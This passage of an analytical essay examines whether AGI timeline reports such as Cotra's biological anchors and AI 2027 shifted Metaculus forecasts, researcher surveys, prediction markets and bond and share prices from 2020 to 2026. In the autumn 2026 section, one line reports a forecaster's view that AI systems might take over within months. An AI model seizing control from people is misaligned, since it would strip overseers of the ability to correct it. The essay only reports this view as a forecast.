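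She can use the same placebo dates to see how much forecasts normally converge. Dillon found that the spread of forecasts on short-range questions was about the same with 32 forecasters as with eight, so herding didn't seem to increase as the crowd grew. But a commenter found that users favour the existing median, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five. If AGI forecasts behave similarly, a sudden narrowing after a report would stand out. However, AGI forecasters can't check their forecasts within a year, as users can with yes-or-no questions, so the AGI question needs its own baseline.

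The last step is to check whether the crowd's forecast was already moving before the report. If it moved 40 days earlier in the month before publication and another 40 days earlier in the month after, the report had no visible effect on the trend. Takagi and Kucur's equation included the previous revision for this reason. Dillon found that the direction of one move in a crowd's forecast didn't predict the direction of the next, which suggests that forecasts don't automatically keep moving the same way. A move before publication could mean that the crowd had already seen news or a draft of the report. The researcher can't be sure which without a record of who saw drafts.

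### Correcting a report's mistake

If a report's date is corrected, forecasters who relied on it should move their own dates in the same direction. Suppose the report that gave 2050 contains an error, and correcting it changes the date to 2035. The forecaster who had moved from 2035 to 2039.5 should return to 2035. The one who had moved from 2060 to 2057 should move further, to 2052.5, because she still gives the report a weight of 0.3 and its date is now earlier.

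Both move 4.5 years earlier, as they also would in response to common evidence. Without the contrast in directions that identified the report's influence the first time, the researcher has to compare people who relied on the report with people who didn't.

The biological anchors report is a natural candidate, because it assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. The image-classifier paper that Cotra mainly used had found that the computation needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly towards a simple benchmark but not towards transformative AI, and she expected many readers to prefer other values. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research suggested the opposite, because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, and building the most advanced AI is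 a hard task.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But he repeated the error of assuming slow algorithmic progress. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures for computation and algorithms into Davidson's model in 2025, the estimate became 2030. Anyone who had treated Cotra's and Davidson's reports as independent reasons to expect AGI after 2040 had counted the same mistake twice.

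A forecaster who took 2043 from Davidson's model should have moved her forecast about 13 years earlier once she accepted Crox's figures. Someone who extrapolated 2043 from benchmark scores had no such mistake to correct, but faster algorithmic progress still gave her a reason to expect AI sooner. If forecasters who followed the report moved 13 years and others moved four, the nine-year difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the followers depended on it. Correcting a mistake in a spreadsheet formula would be a cleaner test, because it would reveal nothing about AI and only the followers would have a reason to move.

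This correction also has no single date. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out early on how little research supported Cotra's rate. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that progress would be faster. Cotra had by then moved her own median to 2040, and Crox's comparison came three years later. Followers could have responded to any of these, so their response would look like a gradual trend to earlier dates rather than a jump.

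A forecaster whose date doesn't move is also hard to interpret. She may have anchored on the number and forgotten where it came from, or never used the report, or not heard about the correction. It is more direct to ask forecasters what rate of algorithmic progress they assume. If those with dates near 2050 mostly answered 30%, they probably got it from Cotra's report. This only works for people who have thought about the rate, and those who simply deferred to the report may not have.

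### How few events there are

Only about five widely read timeline reports came out between 2020 and 2025: Cotra's draft, her 2022 revision, Davidson's model, Aschenbrenner's essays and AI 2027. For a standard test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest average effect that a researcher can expect to find is about

2.8 × (standard deviation of ordinary changes) / √(number of reports)

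The standard deviation of monthly changes can be roughly estimated from the Metaculus medians. If changes in different months are unrelated, it is about 57 days based on the first three periods in the table of median dates, or about 137 days based on all four, after removing waiting drift. With five reports, the smallest detectable effect is then between 71 and 172 days.

A real effect could easily be smaller. Suppose a report's date is one year from the crowd's median, and its readers have a tenth of the crowd's total weight. If they move 39% of the way toward its date, the average in the advice experiments, the crowd's median moves by about 14 days. A researcher would need well over a hundred reports to detect that, even with the lower standard deviation. If the report's date already matches the crowd's median, as the year 2027 did for the weaker question in July 2025, the median cannot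 move any closer to it.

Individual forecasts are very useful for studying a single report. News that moves everyone by the same amount cancels out when the researcher compares early forecasters with late ones, so a few hundred people could be enough to estimate w for AI 2027. But they all read the report in the same month, and anything else that made forecasts converge that month would affect them all. With a thousand forecasters, the researcher could estimate w precisely for that report but still couldn't tell how much the next one will matter.

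## What crowd forecasts and surveys did after reports and model releases

The public record of AGI forecasts consists mostly of medians that someone happened to write down on a particular day, and most of these come from Metaculus's weaker and stronger AGI questions. They are enough for a rough version of the co-movement test, if we allow for the forecast date moving about a day later with each day that passes.

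### 2020 and 2021: GPT-3 and the biological anchors report

The first large move on the weaker question came before Cotra posted her draft report. The median was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By August it was 2032, according to a comment on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a post on the EA Forum. OpenAI released GPT-3 in between, so GPT-3 is a more plausible explanation than the report. But the question was only a few months old, and a few new users can move a small crowd's median a long way.

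Cotra posted the draft on 18 September 2020. According to another comment on Leong's post, the median on the weaker question was 2032 in November, the same as in August. If every user had given Cotra's 2050 the average weight from the advice experiments, the median would have moved to about 2039. The crowd therefore showed no sign of following the report in its first two months, though few users may have read it by then. The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), can't be used for this comparison because it opened on 23 August, only 26 days before the draft, which is too short to establish a baseline.

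Some LessWrong users had arrived at a date close to Cotra's 2050 before she posted her forecast there. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes a LessWrong discussion in which 14 people gave forecasts. Their combined median, weighted by readers' votes, was 20 June 2047, and it already stood at that date on 1 September. The forecasters had interpreted the question in slightly different ways, and the earliest individual median was 2030. Some of them may have seen a draft of Cotra's report or talked to her. But their closeness to 2050 can't have come from her LessWrong post, though someone who looked only at forecasts from late 2020 might have assumed it did.

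Over the following year, the crowd moved towards 2050. The weaker median reached 2047 by October 2021, 15 years later than in November 2020, and the passage of time explains only about one of those years. The stronger median also drifted later through 2021, according to comments on a chart in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong post from spring 2023. Perhaps Cotra's date spread slowly. Progress in AI doesn't explain the drift towards later dates, and one commenter remembered 2021 as a year of important research in favour of simply making models larger. A commenter on Leong's post suggested that users were disappointed when OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4. The median ended up near its level from before GPT-3, which fits that explanation too.

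This move looks more like the influence of a report than any other before 2022. But a forecaster who followed Cotra's report carefully would have put the weaker event well before 2050, because passing its four tests is much easier than transforming the economy. Comments from 2021 in which users cited her report would be better evidence of its influence than the drift.

### Spring 2022

The weaker median had been in the 2040s for about a year when it suddenly fell in April 2022. Leong recorded 2036 on 12 April, and six days later Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) recorded 2033. None of the widely read timeline reports came out that spring, but three AI results did. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions, and Google presented PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper suggested that developers could get better language models from the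 same amount of computation.

Scott Alexander wasn't sure that the obvious explanation, shared evidence, was enough. He could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade, yet this time the crowd's expected wait had fallen from about 20 years to about ten. He suggested that a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky might be another cause. Early that month, Yudkowsky had written that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained almost nothing new about dates, but many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander worried about an information cascade in an insular group, and said he didn't know whether panic could move a forecast.

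If it could, a search for forecasts near a published date would miss the effect, because Yudkowsky's post gave no date to copy.

The crowd also changed. A commenter on Leong's post noted that the question had gone from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month. Under Metaculus's recency weighting, those 70 newcomers would have held about seven eighths of the total weight if none of the earlier users had updated. Some earlier users surely did update, but the mid-April median may still mostly reflect people who hadn't forecast on the question in March. The newcomers could have come because of the models, Yudkowsky's post or the news that the median was falling.

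One user who did update explained that he had forecast the weaker event for 2034, when the crowd was at 2042, partly because he doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that could both converse and play video games. DeepMind then presented Gato, a single model that did both, and he moved his forecast to 2026. He said he tended to defer somewhat to the crowd, but in response to Gato he moved further from the crowd's earlier date of 2042.

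The start of the stronger median's fall is harder to date. One commenter on the chart saw a turning point around December 2021, before any of the spring's models. Another thought the data were too noisy to pick a month, noting that some forecasts made in early 2022 were for later dates than those made in late 2021. Any trend also depends heavily on the period chosen. A line through the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and implied AGI in October 2025, while one that started in 2022 fell by 16 years per year and implied AGI by October 31, 2023.

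### Cotra's move to 2040

Cotra announced her median of 2040 in August 2022, four months after the fall on the weaker question, so her announcement can't have caused that fall. The crowd may have influenced her, but she had another source for the number. After her 2020 draft, Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had released a version of her model that treated a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis. When her own median was still later than 2040, Cotra noted that Costa's version would give 2040 if her other assumptions stayed the same.

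Cotra's date for AGI was also much later than that of some forecasters she might have copied. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted the date that the site's best forecasters would give for AGI. When the question closed in late April, the crowd's prediction was May 2035. The best forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, ten years earlier than the date Cotra gave a month later, although the definitions of AGI may differ.

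The stronger question shows what happened to the crowd after her announcement.

| When in 2022 | Median on the stronger question |
|---|---|
| At one point in July | June 2036 |
| August | Cotra announces 2040 |
| At one point in September | July 2043 |
| 11 October | 2039 |
| 31 October | 2040 |

The crowd's date was earlier than Cotra's in July, moved later after her announcement, and almost exactly matched hers in October. This initially looks like the best evidence of copying in the record, because users responding to the same progress that persuaded Cotra should have moved earlier.

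But the forecasts moved much too far for copying to explain. If every user had moved 39% of the way from 2036 to 2040, the median would have shifted by a year and a half, but it shifted by seven. People copying an author's forecast of 2040 would also have no reason to go past it to 2043. The July and September figures come from a forecaster who wanted to make a point about volatility. He had predicted that within three years the median would move at least five years earlier and also at least five years later. He listed the figures to show that both had happened, so they probably exaggerate the change between two typical days. Meanwhile, the median on the weaker question moved away from 2040, from 2033 in April to 2028 at the end of October.

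The crowd's median ranged from 2036 to 2043 within a few months, so it would have been close to 2040 on some days whatever Cotra thought. The closeness of the crowd's 2039 to her 2040 on 11 October is therefore weak evidence of influence in either direction. With individual forecasts, we could check whether, in August, users with dates before 2040 changed to later ones, and whether those who did had read her post.

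### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the surveys of researchers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By that spring, the Metaculus median for the stronger version of AGI had moved from 2040 at the end of October to roughly 2033. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* puts the median for weak AGI a little over two years away. Davidson's model, the main timeline report of 2023, gave 2043. Forecasters who followed it from 2040 would have moved later, so copying Davidson can't explain the move to 2033, though forecasters could still have copied each other.

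AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier, as those on forecasting sites did. The median in surveys of AI researchers was near 2060 in both 2019 and 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in a survey conducted in December 2024.

The 13-year change from 2022 to 2023 is the easiest to interpret, because AI Impacts asked about the same event in both years. It recruited from more conferences in 2023, so some of the change could come from who answered, but the new respondents would have to be very different to account for all 13 years. No popular report of that period gave a date near 2047 for researchers to copy, and they had all seen ChatGPT.

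Respondents to the 2019 survey estimated when machines would outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The 2019 milestone is easier and should come sooner, so the two medians near 2060 suggest that researchers had become somewhat more optimistic by 2022, though by an unknown amount. The biological anchors report, GPT-3, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all came out between the two surveys. If every respondent had read the report and given it the average weight, it would have moved the median about four years earlier, but the difference in wording could hide a change of that size. The 2022 survey closed in early August, too soon for Cotra's 2040 forecast to have had much effect.

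The December 2024 result is also hard to compare with the others, because a five-year difference could easily come from the sample or the wording. It does show that at least one group of researchers had a median forecast in the early 2040s four months before AI 2027 came out.

Researchers often reacted to evidence late. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they said 2025, although AI systems could arguably do it already. Because of such delays, a change in forecasts after a report is weak evidence that the report caused it. If researchers were still adjusting their forecasts to ChatGPT through 2025, their dates would have moved earlier after AI 2027 was published even if none of them had read it.

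### 2025: AI 2027

In late 2024 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recalls that Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Around the same time, according to Wiblin, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something similar in two or three. AI 2027 was published that April, and Wiblin says the enormous coverage of it "definitely shifted the vibes".

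The forecasts moved the other way, toward later dates. According to Wiblin, the median for Metaculus's stronger AGI question was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 when he recorded the episode on 29 January 2026. The median moved 28 months later over 13 months, so the expected wait grew by 15 months. The starting figure is uncertain. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) put the same median at about mid-2030 in early February 2025, and an undated copy of the question, from when it had 1,499 forecasters, shows April 2030. If the median did fall to 2030 that winter, it then moved back by more than 28 months.

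If a crowd forecasting July 2031 had copied a date from one of AI 2027's authors, its forecast would have moved earlier, or stayed where it was if the date was Lifland's 2031. A crowd whose forecast moved to 2033 had not copied any of those dates.

Wiblin attributes the longer timelines to evidence. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and programming and hoped that the skills would carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but mostly they didn't. One senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this failure had lengthened his own timeline. Analysts also realised that much of the improvement had come from giving models more time to think, and that increasing this time again by the same factor would be too expensive. Wiblin isn't very confident in this explanation, but most named forecasters moved the same way. In a compilation of people who had published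 at least two AGI forecasts, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier during 2025.

### Did the crowd follow the authors to later dates?

The AI 2027 team also lengthened its forecasts, so the crowd may have been following the team. Kokotajlo's date had reached about 2030 by late 2025. At the end of December, the AI Futures Project released a new model that moved its dates one to two years later. Wiblin says the first version left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements as AI gets better.

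Metaculus's stronger median was June 2033 on 4 November 2025. By then, nearly two months before the new model came out, it had moved 23 of the 28 months it would move in total, so most of the change can't have come from that model. Some of it could have come from Kokotajlo's earlier remarks, because his date was moving later over the same months. We don't have enough dated values from mid-2025 to tell whether his date or the crowd's median moved first.

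AI 2027 may still have pulled the crowd towards earlier dates, if the median would have moved even later without it. If every user had taken 2028 from the scenario and given it a weight of 0.39, the pull would have been about 16 months, and without the report the median would have ended the year around March 2035. If readers held only a tenth of the crowd's weight, the pull would have been about seven weeks, far too little to see in a series this volatile.

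AI 2027's forecasts lengthened by one to two years, and the crowd's lengthened by about 15 months more than the passage of time alone would explain. If AI 2027 had been strongly holding the crowd's forecast near its original dates, the crowd should have moved much less than that. The comparison is rough, because the AI 2027 revision was partly a correction to its own model and its forecasters may have been anchored on the dates they had published. But it doesn't support the idea that the report had a large hidden influence on the crowd.

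A short-lived effect is harder to rule out. In April and May 2025, when coverage peaked, the median might have moved to an earlier date, then moved back by November.

### The first half of 2026

Within weeks of Wiblin's recording, experts were moving their forecasts to earlier dates again, 80,000 Hours reported in an update to the episode. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both companies said the models had helped to develop themselves. 80,000 Hours suspected that some of the shift was self-reinforcing hype, and that opinion would change more than the technology had.

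The table below gives the dated medians for the whole period. The third column is the change in the stronger median from the row above, minus one month for each month that passed.

| Date | Stronger question | Change beyond waiting | Weaker question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | no value |
| 4 November 2025 | June 2033 | 13 months later | November 2027 |
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 2 months later | no value |
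| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 8 months earlier | no value |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 8 months earlier | no value |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 2 months later | June 2028 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 5 months earlier | August 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 26 months earlier | September 2027 |

The stronger median moved 14 months earlier between late January and mid-March, according to copies of the Metaculus question from February and March. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't shorten their forecasts until April. The crowd didn't shorten its forecast further over the next two months, and by Metaculus's list of 20 June the stronger median had moved five months later, slightly more than the passage of time would explain.

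METR published its result for Mythos on 8 May, and the crowd doesn't seem to have responded much to that either. Perhaps users had already expected the result after the February releases, or some less encouraging news offset it. A crowd that ignores a report isn't necessarily responding to the evidence instead.

Named forecasters were more unanimous. Everyone in the compilation who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, which is what we'd expect if they had all seen the same new models. But people are more likely to publish a new forecast when their view has changed, so those who saw the same models and kept their dates may be missing. The compiler also had to judge whether different definitions of AGI were similar enough to compare. And because the forecasts are grouped into four rough periods, we can't tell who moved first.

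The compiler had also moved his forecast earlier. One reason he gave was that other people's updates suggested how he might soon update himself, so he took them as evidence that he should update now. This may be sensible, but it means that his forecast and theirs are not separate responses to the new models. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both worked on AI 2027, rely on each other in a similar way. In the AI Futures Project's second-quarter update, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's speed-up of programming was growing. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. He chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling time was longer.

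### Two questions that moved in opposite directions

From November 2025 to July 2026, the stronger median moved eight months earlier while the weaker one moved nine months later. Shared evidence about AI progress should normally move both in the same direction. Copying could explain why they moved in opposite directions. If some users adopted a date of about 2030, as Kokotajlo had by late 2025, the stronger median would move earlier from 2033 and the weaker one would move later from 2027.

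But if we remove waiting drift, the weaker median hardly moved, and the stronger one moved earlier by about 17 months. There is then no longer any sign that the two medians were converging on a date between them.

The remaining difference could come from the questions themselves. Better programming agents are a good reason to expect a system that can pass the exams and programming problems in the stronger question. They matter less to a forecaster who thinks the weaker question's resolution depends mainly on someone holding a suitable Turing test or getting a language model to play Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasts that nobody has updated could also have kept the weaker question's median from moving.

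### LEAP's repeated question

Unlike Metaculus's medians, LEAP can show whether the same people changed their minds, on at least one question. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The answers aren't dates for AGI, but people who expect AGI sooner usually also expect a larger impact by 2040.

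Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose only a little.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April and May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so the average change was small even though some participants changed their answers a lot. The most common answer among superforecasters changed more visibly. In 2025, 38% of them thought the likeliest outcome was a technology of the decade, and in 2026, 43% thought it was a technology of the century.

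AI 2027 had been out for at least two months when the panel first answered, so these changes don't measure its initial effect. Its authors then moved their forecasts later and, in April 2026, earlier again. A panelist who copied each revision might have ended up with roughly the same forecast she started with.

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This could be because both groups copied a common source, or because the evidence surprised the superforecasters more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, so they had more to correct. The public had also underestimated progress badly, but its average forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most people don't follow AI closely enough to notice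 their mistakes.

LEAP's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, come from the second of these surveys. They will be useful for this test once the panel answers the same question again.

### Autumn 2026

Between late July and 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the stronger question moved 23 months earlier, to 8 November 2030. The median for the weaker question moved almost a year earlier between late July and late October.

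| Stronger question | 20 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | March 2029 | March 2028 | 2.7 years, then 1.4 |
| Median | February 2033 | November 2030 | 6.6 years, then 4.0 |
| Upper quartile | June 2041 | October 2036 | 15 years, then 10 |

The lower quartile moved a year earlier, but it should have moved later if users had been converging on a date of about 2030. The time remaining until each quartile date fell by between a third and a half, which is roughly what we'd expect if users had concluded that progress was faster than they had thought. Copying a date in 2027 could produce a similar pattern, so the quartiles alone can't rule out copying.

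The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update probably didn't cause the change in forecasts. It came out no earlier than late July, since it mentions Anthropic's Opus 5, but it reported that the project's timelines had become only slightly shorter. Todd's comparison gives forecasters a better reason to change their forecasts. According to Todd, almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. His article only appeared on 24 October, but forecasters could have noticed the same errors as results came in.

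In November, METR published a report on progress inside Anthropic, and many forecasters reconsidered their dates, including the AI Futures Project and Christiano, who now thought that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. On this view, people changed their minds because the information came from METR. But a company has reasons to exaggerate its progress, so outside confirmation adds evidence, and forecasters could reasonably give METR's account more weight.

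Many respondents in Clarke's survey deferred to Kokotajlo and Christiano, who have now both revised their views in response to the same METR report. Someone who changes her own forecast because both of them changed theirs counts much of that report twice, or three times if she has also read it herself.

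## Prediction markets and financial markets

A trader who copies a mistaken date from a report can lose money, while a Metaculus user who does so loses points. Other traders can also profit by betting against the mistaken trader. Sarma and colleagues count prediction markets among their independent sources of AGI forecasts, and they give some weight to spending on AI because investors have "skin in the game". If the risk of losing money makes people check a report before they follow it, market prices should depend less on reports than other forecasts do.

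### Betting against a mistaken report

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI before 2030. It costs 30 cents, which is what careful traders think it is worth. A popular report then makes AGI look closer than it is, its readers buy, and the price rises to 45 cents. A trader who has found the report's mistake can spend 55 cents on the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no announcement. She thinks it is worth 70 cents, so she expects a profit of 27%. Her purchases push the first contract's price back towards 30 cents without her having to persuade any of the report's readers.

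But if the contract settles in four years, her expected 27% gain is only 6.2% a year. Government bonds that yield 4.25% would turn her 55 cents into 65 with almost no risk. Once the opposite contract costs more than 59 cents, she can expect to earn more from the bonds, so she stops buying. The first contract then still costs 41 cents, and nearly three quarters of the report's effect remains. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes, and contracts that settle within days don't have it. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that an active Polymarket contract on the week of GPT-5's release began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the release.

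Traders can also make money from a report they think is wrong. If our trader expects it to get heavy press coverage, she can buy at 30 cents and make 50% by selling at 45 a month later, before other people lose interest. That is more than she would expect to make in four years by correcting the mistake, and her purchase moves the price towards the report's date even sooner.

The best-known AGI contracts also depend on what OpenAI says. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of Kalshi's contracts, they pay out if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by then. She thinks there is a 70% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI if it existed, and a 10% chance if it didn't. A contract that pays $1 is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 cents to her. If a report raises her probability of AGI to 60%, the value rises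 to only 46 cents. It would rise just as much if she kept her probability of AGI at 50% but raised her probability of a false announcement from 10% to 22%.

### AGI contracts in 2025 and 2026

Too few prices are available to show whether AI 2027 affected these markets. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) opened on 28 October 2025, more than six months after AI 2027 came out and almost three months after GPT-5. Published accounts of the Kalshi and Manifold contracts don't appear to give prices from just before and just after AI 2027. The exchanges' own trading records could supply these prices.

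For early 2026 there are a few Kalshi prices, from PredictStreet (2026), Octagon AI and Solflare.

| When in 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February (PredictStreet) | no value | no value | 42% |
| Undated, before 16 March (Octagon AI) | 16% | 28% | 48% |
| About 3 April (Solflare) | 15% | 26% | 44% |

The median date on Metaculus's stronger question became much earlier around the early-February releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but the Kalshi price for 2030 was only two points higher in April than in February. The passage of time alone would have lowered that price by about one point, so the new models could have raised it by at most three points. We also don't know whether the February price was recorded before or after the releases.

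Even the six-point difference between 42% and 48% may mean little. In Octagon AI's figures, a bet on an announcement before 2030 cost 48 cents and a bet against it cost 57 cents. Betting against at 57 cents is the same as selling the first contract at 43, so its price could have been anywhere from 43 to 48 cents. This five-cent gap was only one cent for the two earlier deadlines, as we'd expect if traders dislike tying up money for years.

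The next major release was GPT-5.5 on 23 April. About three weeks earlier, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 was 15%. In May, Polymarket's price for nearly the same event was 14%. With less time left before the deadline, the 15% would have fallen to about 13% without any news, so traders seem to have barely reacted to the release. The two prices don't independently confirm each other, because traders can profit from any large difference between them by taking opposite sides of the bet on the two exchanges.

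By May the Polymarket contract had attracted $68,600 of trading, or roughly $350 a day. Contracts on GPT-5.5's release date attracted $342,392 in 24 hours, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*. But more trading doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalshi's contracts for the rental price of AI chips had $4.4 million in volume by late July, yet two days before they closed, their prices were typically still about 10% away from the final value, according to the research firm Allium, cited in Fortune (2026).

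If a market price followed a report, news articles could cite that price, and readers might mistake it for a separate forecast. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) found that after a price moved by at least five points, news articles cited the market's odds about a third more often than usual over the next three days. It found no such increase for technology markets, perhaps because journalists already cover product announcements directly. News citations therefore probably spread prices less for AGI contracts than for election contracts.

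### Bond yields around model releases

Government bonds trade so heavily that a few people persuaded by a report can't move their prices. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so either belief should raise interest rates. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay from January 2023, put Cotra's probabilities into a standard model of economic growth and found that they implied substantially higher real interest rates than investors were getting. So bond investors either hadn't adopted her dates or hadn't acted on them. The essay treats this as a reason to doubt short timelines, and adds that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise.

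Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields changed when new AI models came out. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. According to MIT Sloan, the 2025 version used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

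They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and again with 15 days on each side. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders sometimes had early access to the models. It had a p-value of 0.04 for the shorter window and 0.13 for the longer one when compared with 5,000 sets of random placebo dates from the same years and adjusted for the number of bonds tested. A second test, which shifted the yields in time, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15. The pooled evidence for a fall is moderate.

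The link between releases and falling yields is stronger when Metaculus's forecasts are taken into account. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median on Metaculus's stronger AGI question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.04. In the shorter window, releases with larger moves to earlier dates also tended to have larger falls in yields.

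Bond investors and Metaculus users were probably both responding to the models, because investors are unlikely to have been copying a forecasting website. This is some evidence that Metaculus users don't only repeat each other. But none of the 30 events was a timeline report, so the study doesn't show how investors respond to one. Nobody could isolate the effect of AI 2027 on bonds using yields from the week it came out. It was published seven trading days after Gemini 2.5 and seven before GPT-4.1, inside the windows for both, and one day after Donald Trump announced tariffs that shook markets around the world.

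The direction of the change is also puzzling, because faster AI progress should raise yields in the standard theory. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases these would add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. They acknowledge that such large changes may seem surprising, and discuss three other explanations:

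- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer even as the economy grows.
- AI may enrich wealthy households, which save more of their money and so increase demand for bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default didn't clearly change around the releases, which counts somewhat against this one.

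The fall in yields may also depend on which models a study includes. Björkegren studied 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around the open ones. Across all releases, the change was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's median earlier and those that moved it later, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi's result. If investors mainly care about who will profit from AI, yields are a poor measure of when they expect AGI.

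Share prices have a more obvious link to AI companies' progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared shares that tend to move with AI news and shares that don't. The AI-linked shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points in the three trading days around 29 releases by leading developers, and by 0.3 points around 36 releases by other developers. That also looks like a response to evidence, since more important models had larger effects. But a new model can raise AI companies' expected profits without changing anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

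### When a scenario moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay set in June 2028, in which AI agents have taken many white-collar jobs and caused an economic crisis. It called this "a scenario, not a prediction". The next day, Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported that shares in DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell more than 8%. Uber, Mastercard, Visa and other companies named in the essay fell at least 3%. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

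If share prices already reflect public facts, an essay that contains no new facts shouldn't move them. When one does, traders must be responding to the essay itself or to each other's reactions to it. Such a price move is therefore more informative than one that follows a model release, which provides evidence about AI even if nobody publishes a forecast.

The reaction was large for a hypothetical scenario. Suppose the scenario would halve DoorDash's value. To justify an 8% fall, investors would then have had to raise its probability by 16 percentage points over a weekend. Some may have done so because they learned from the essay about a risk they had overlooked. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to sell.

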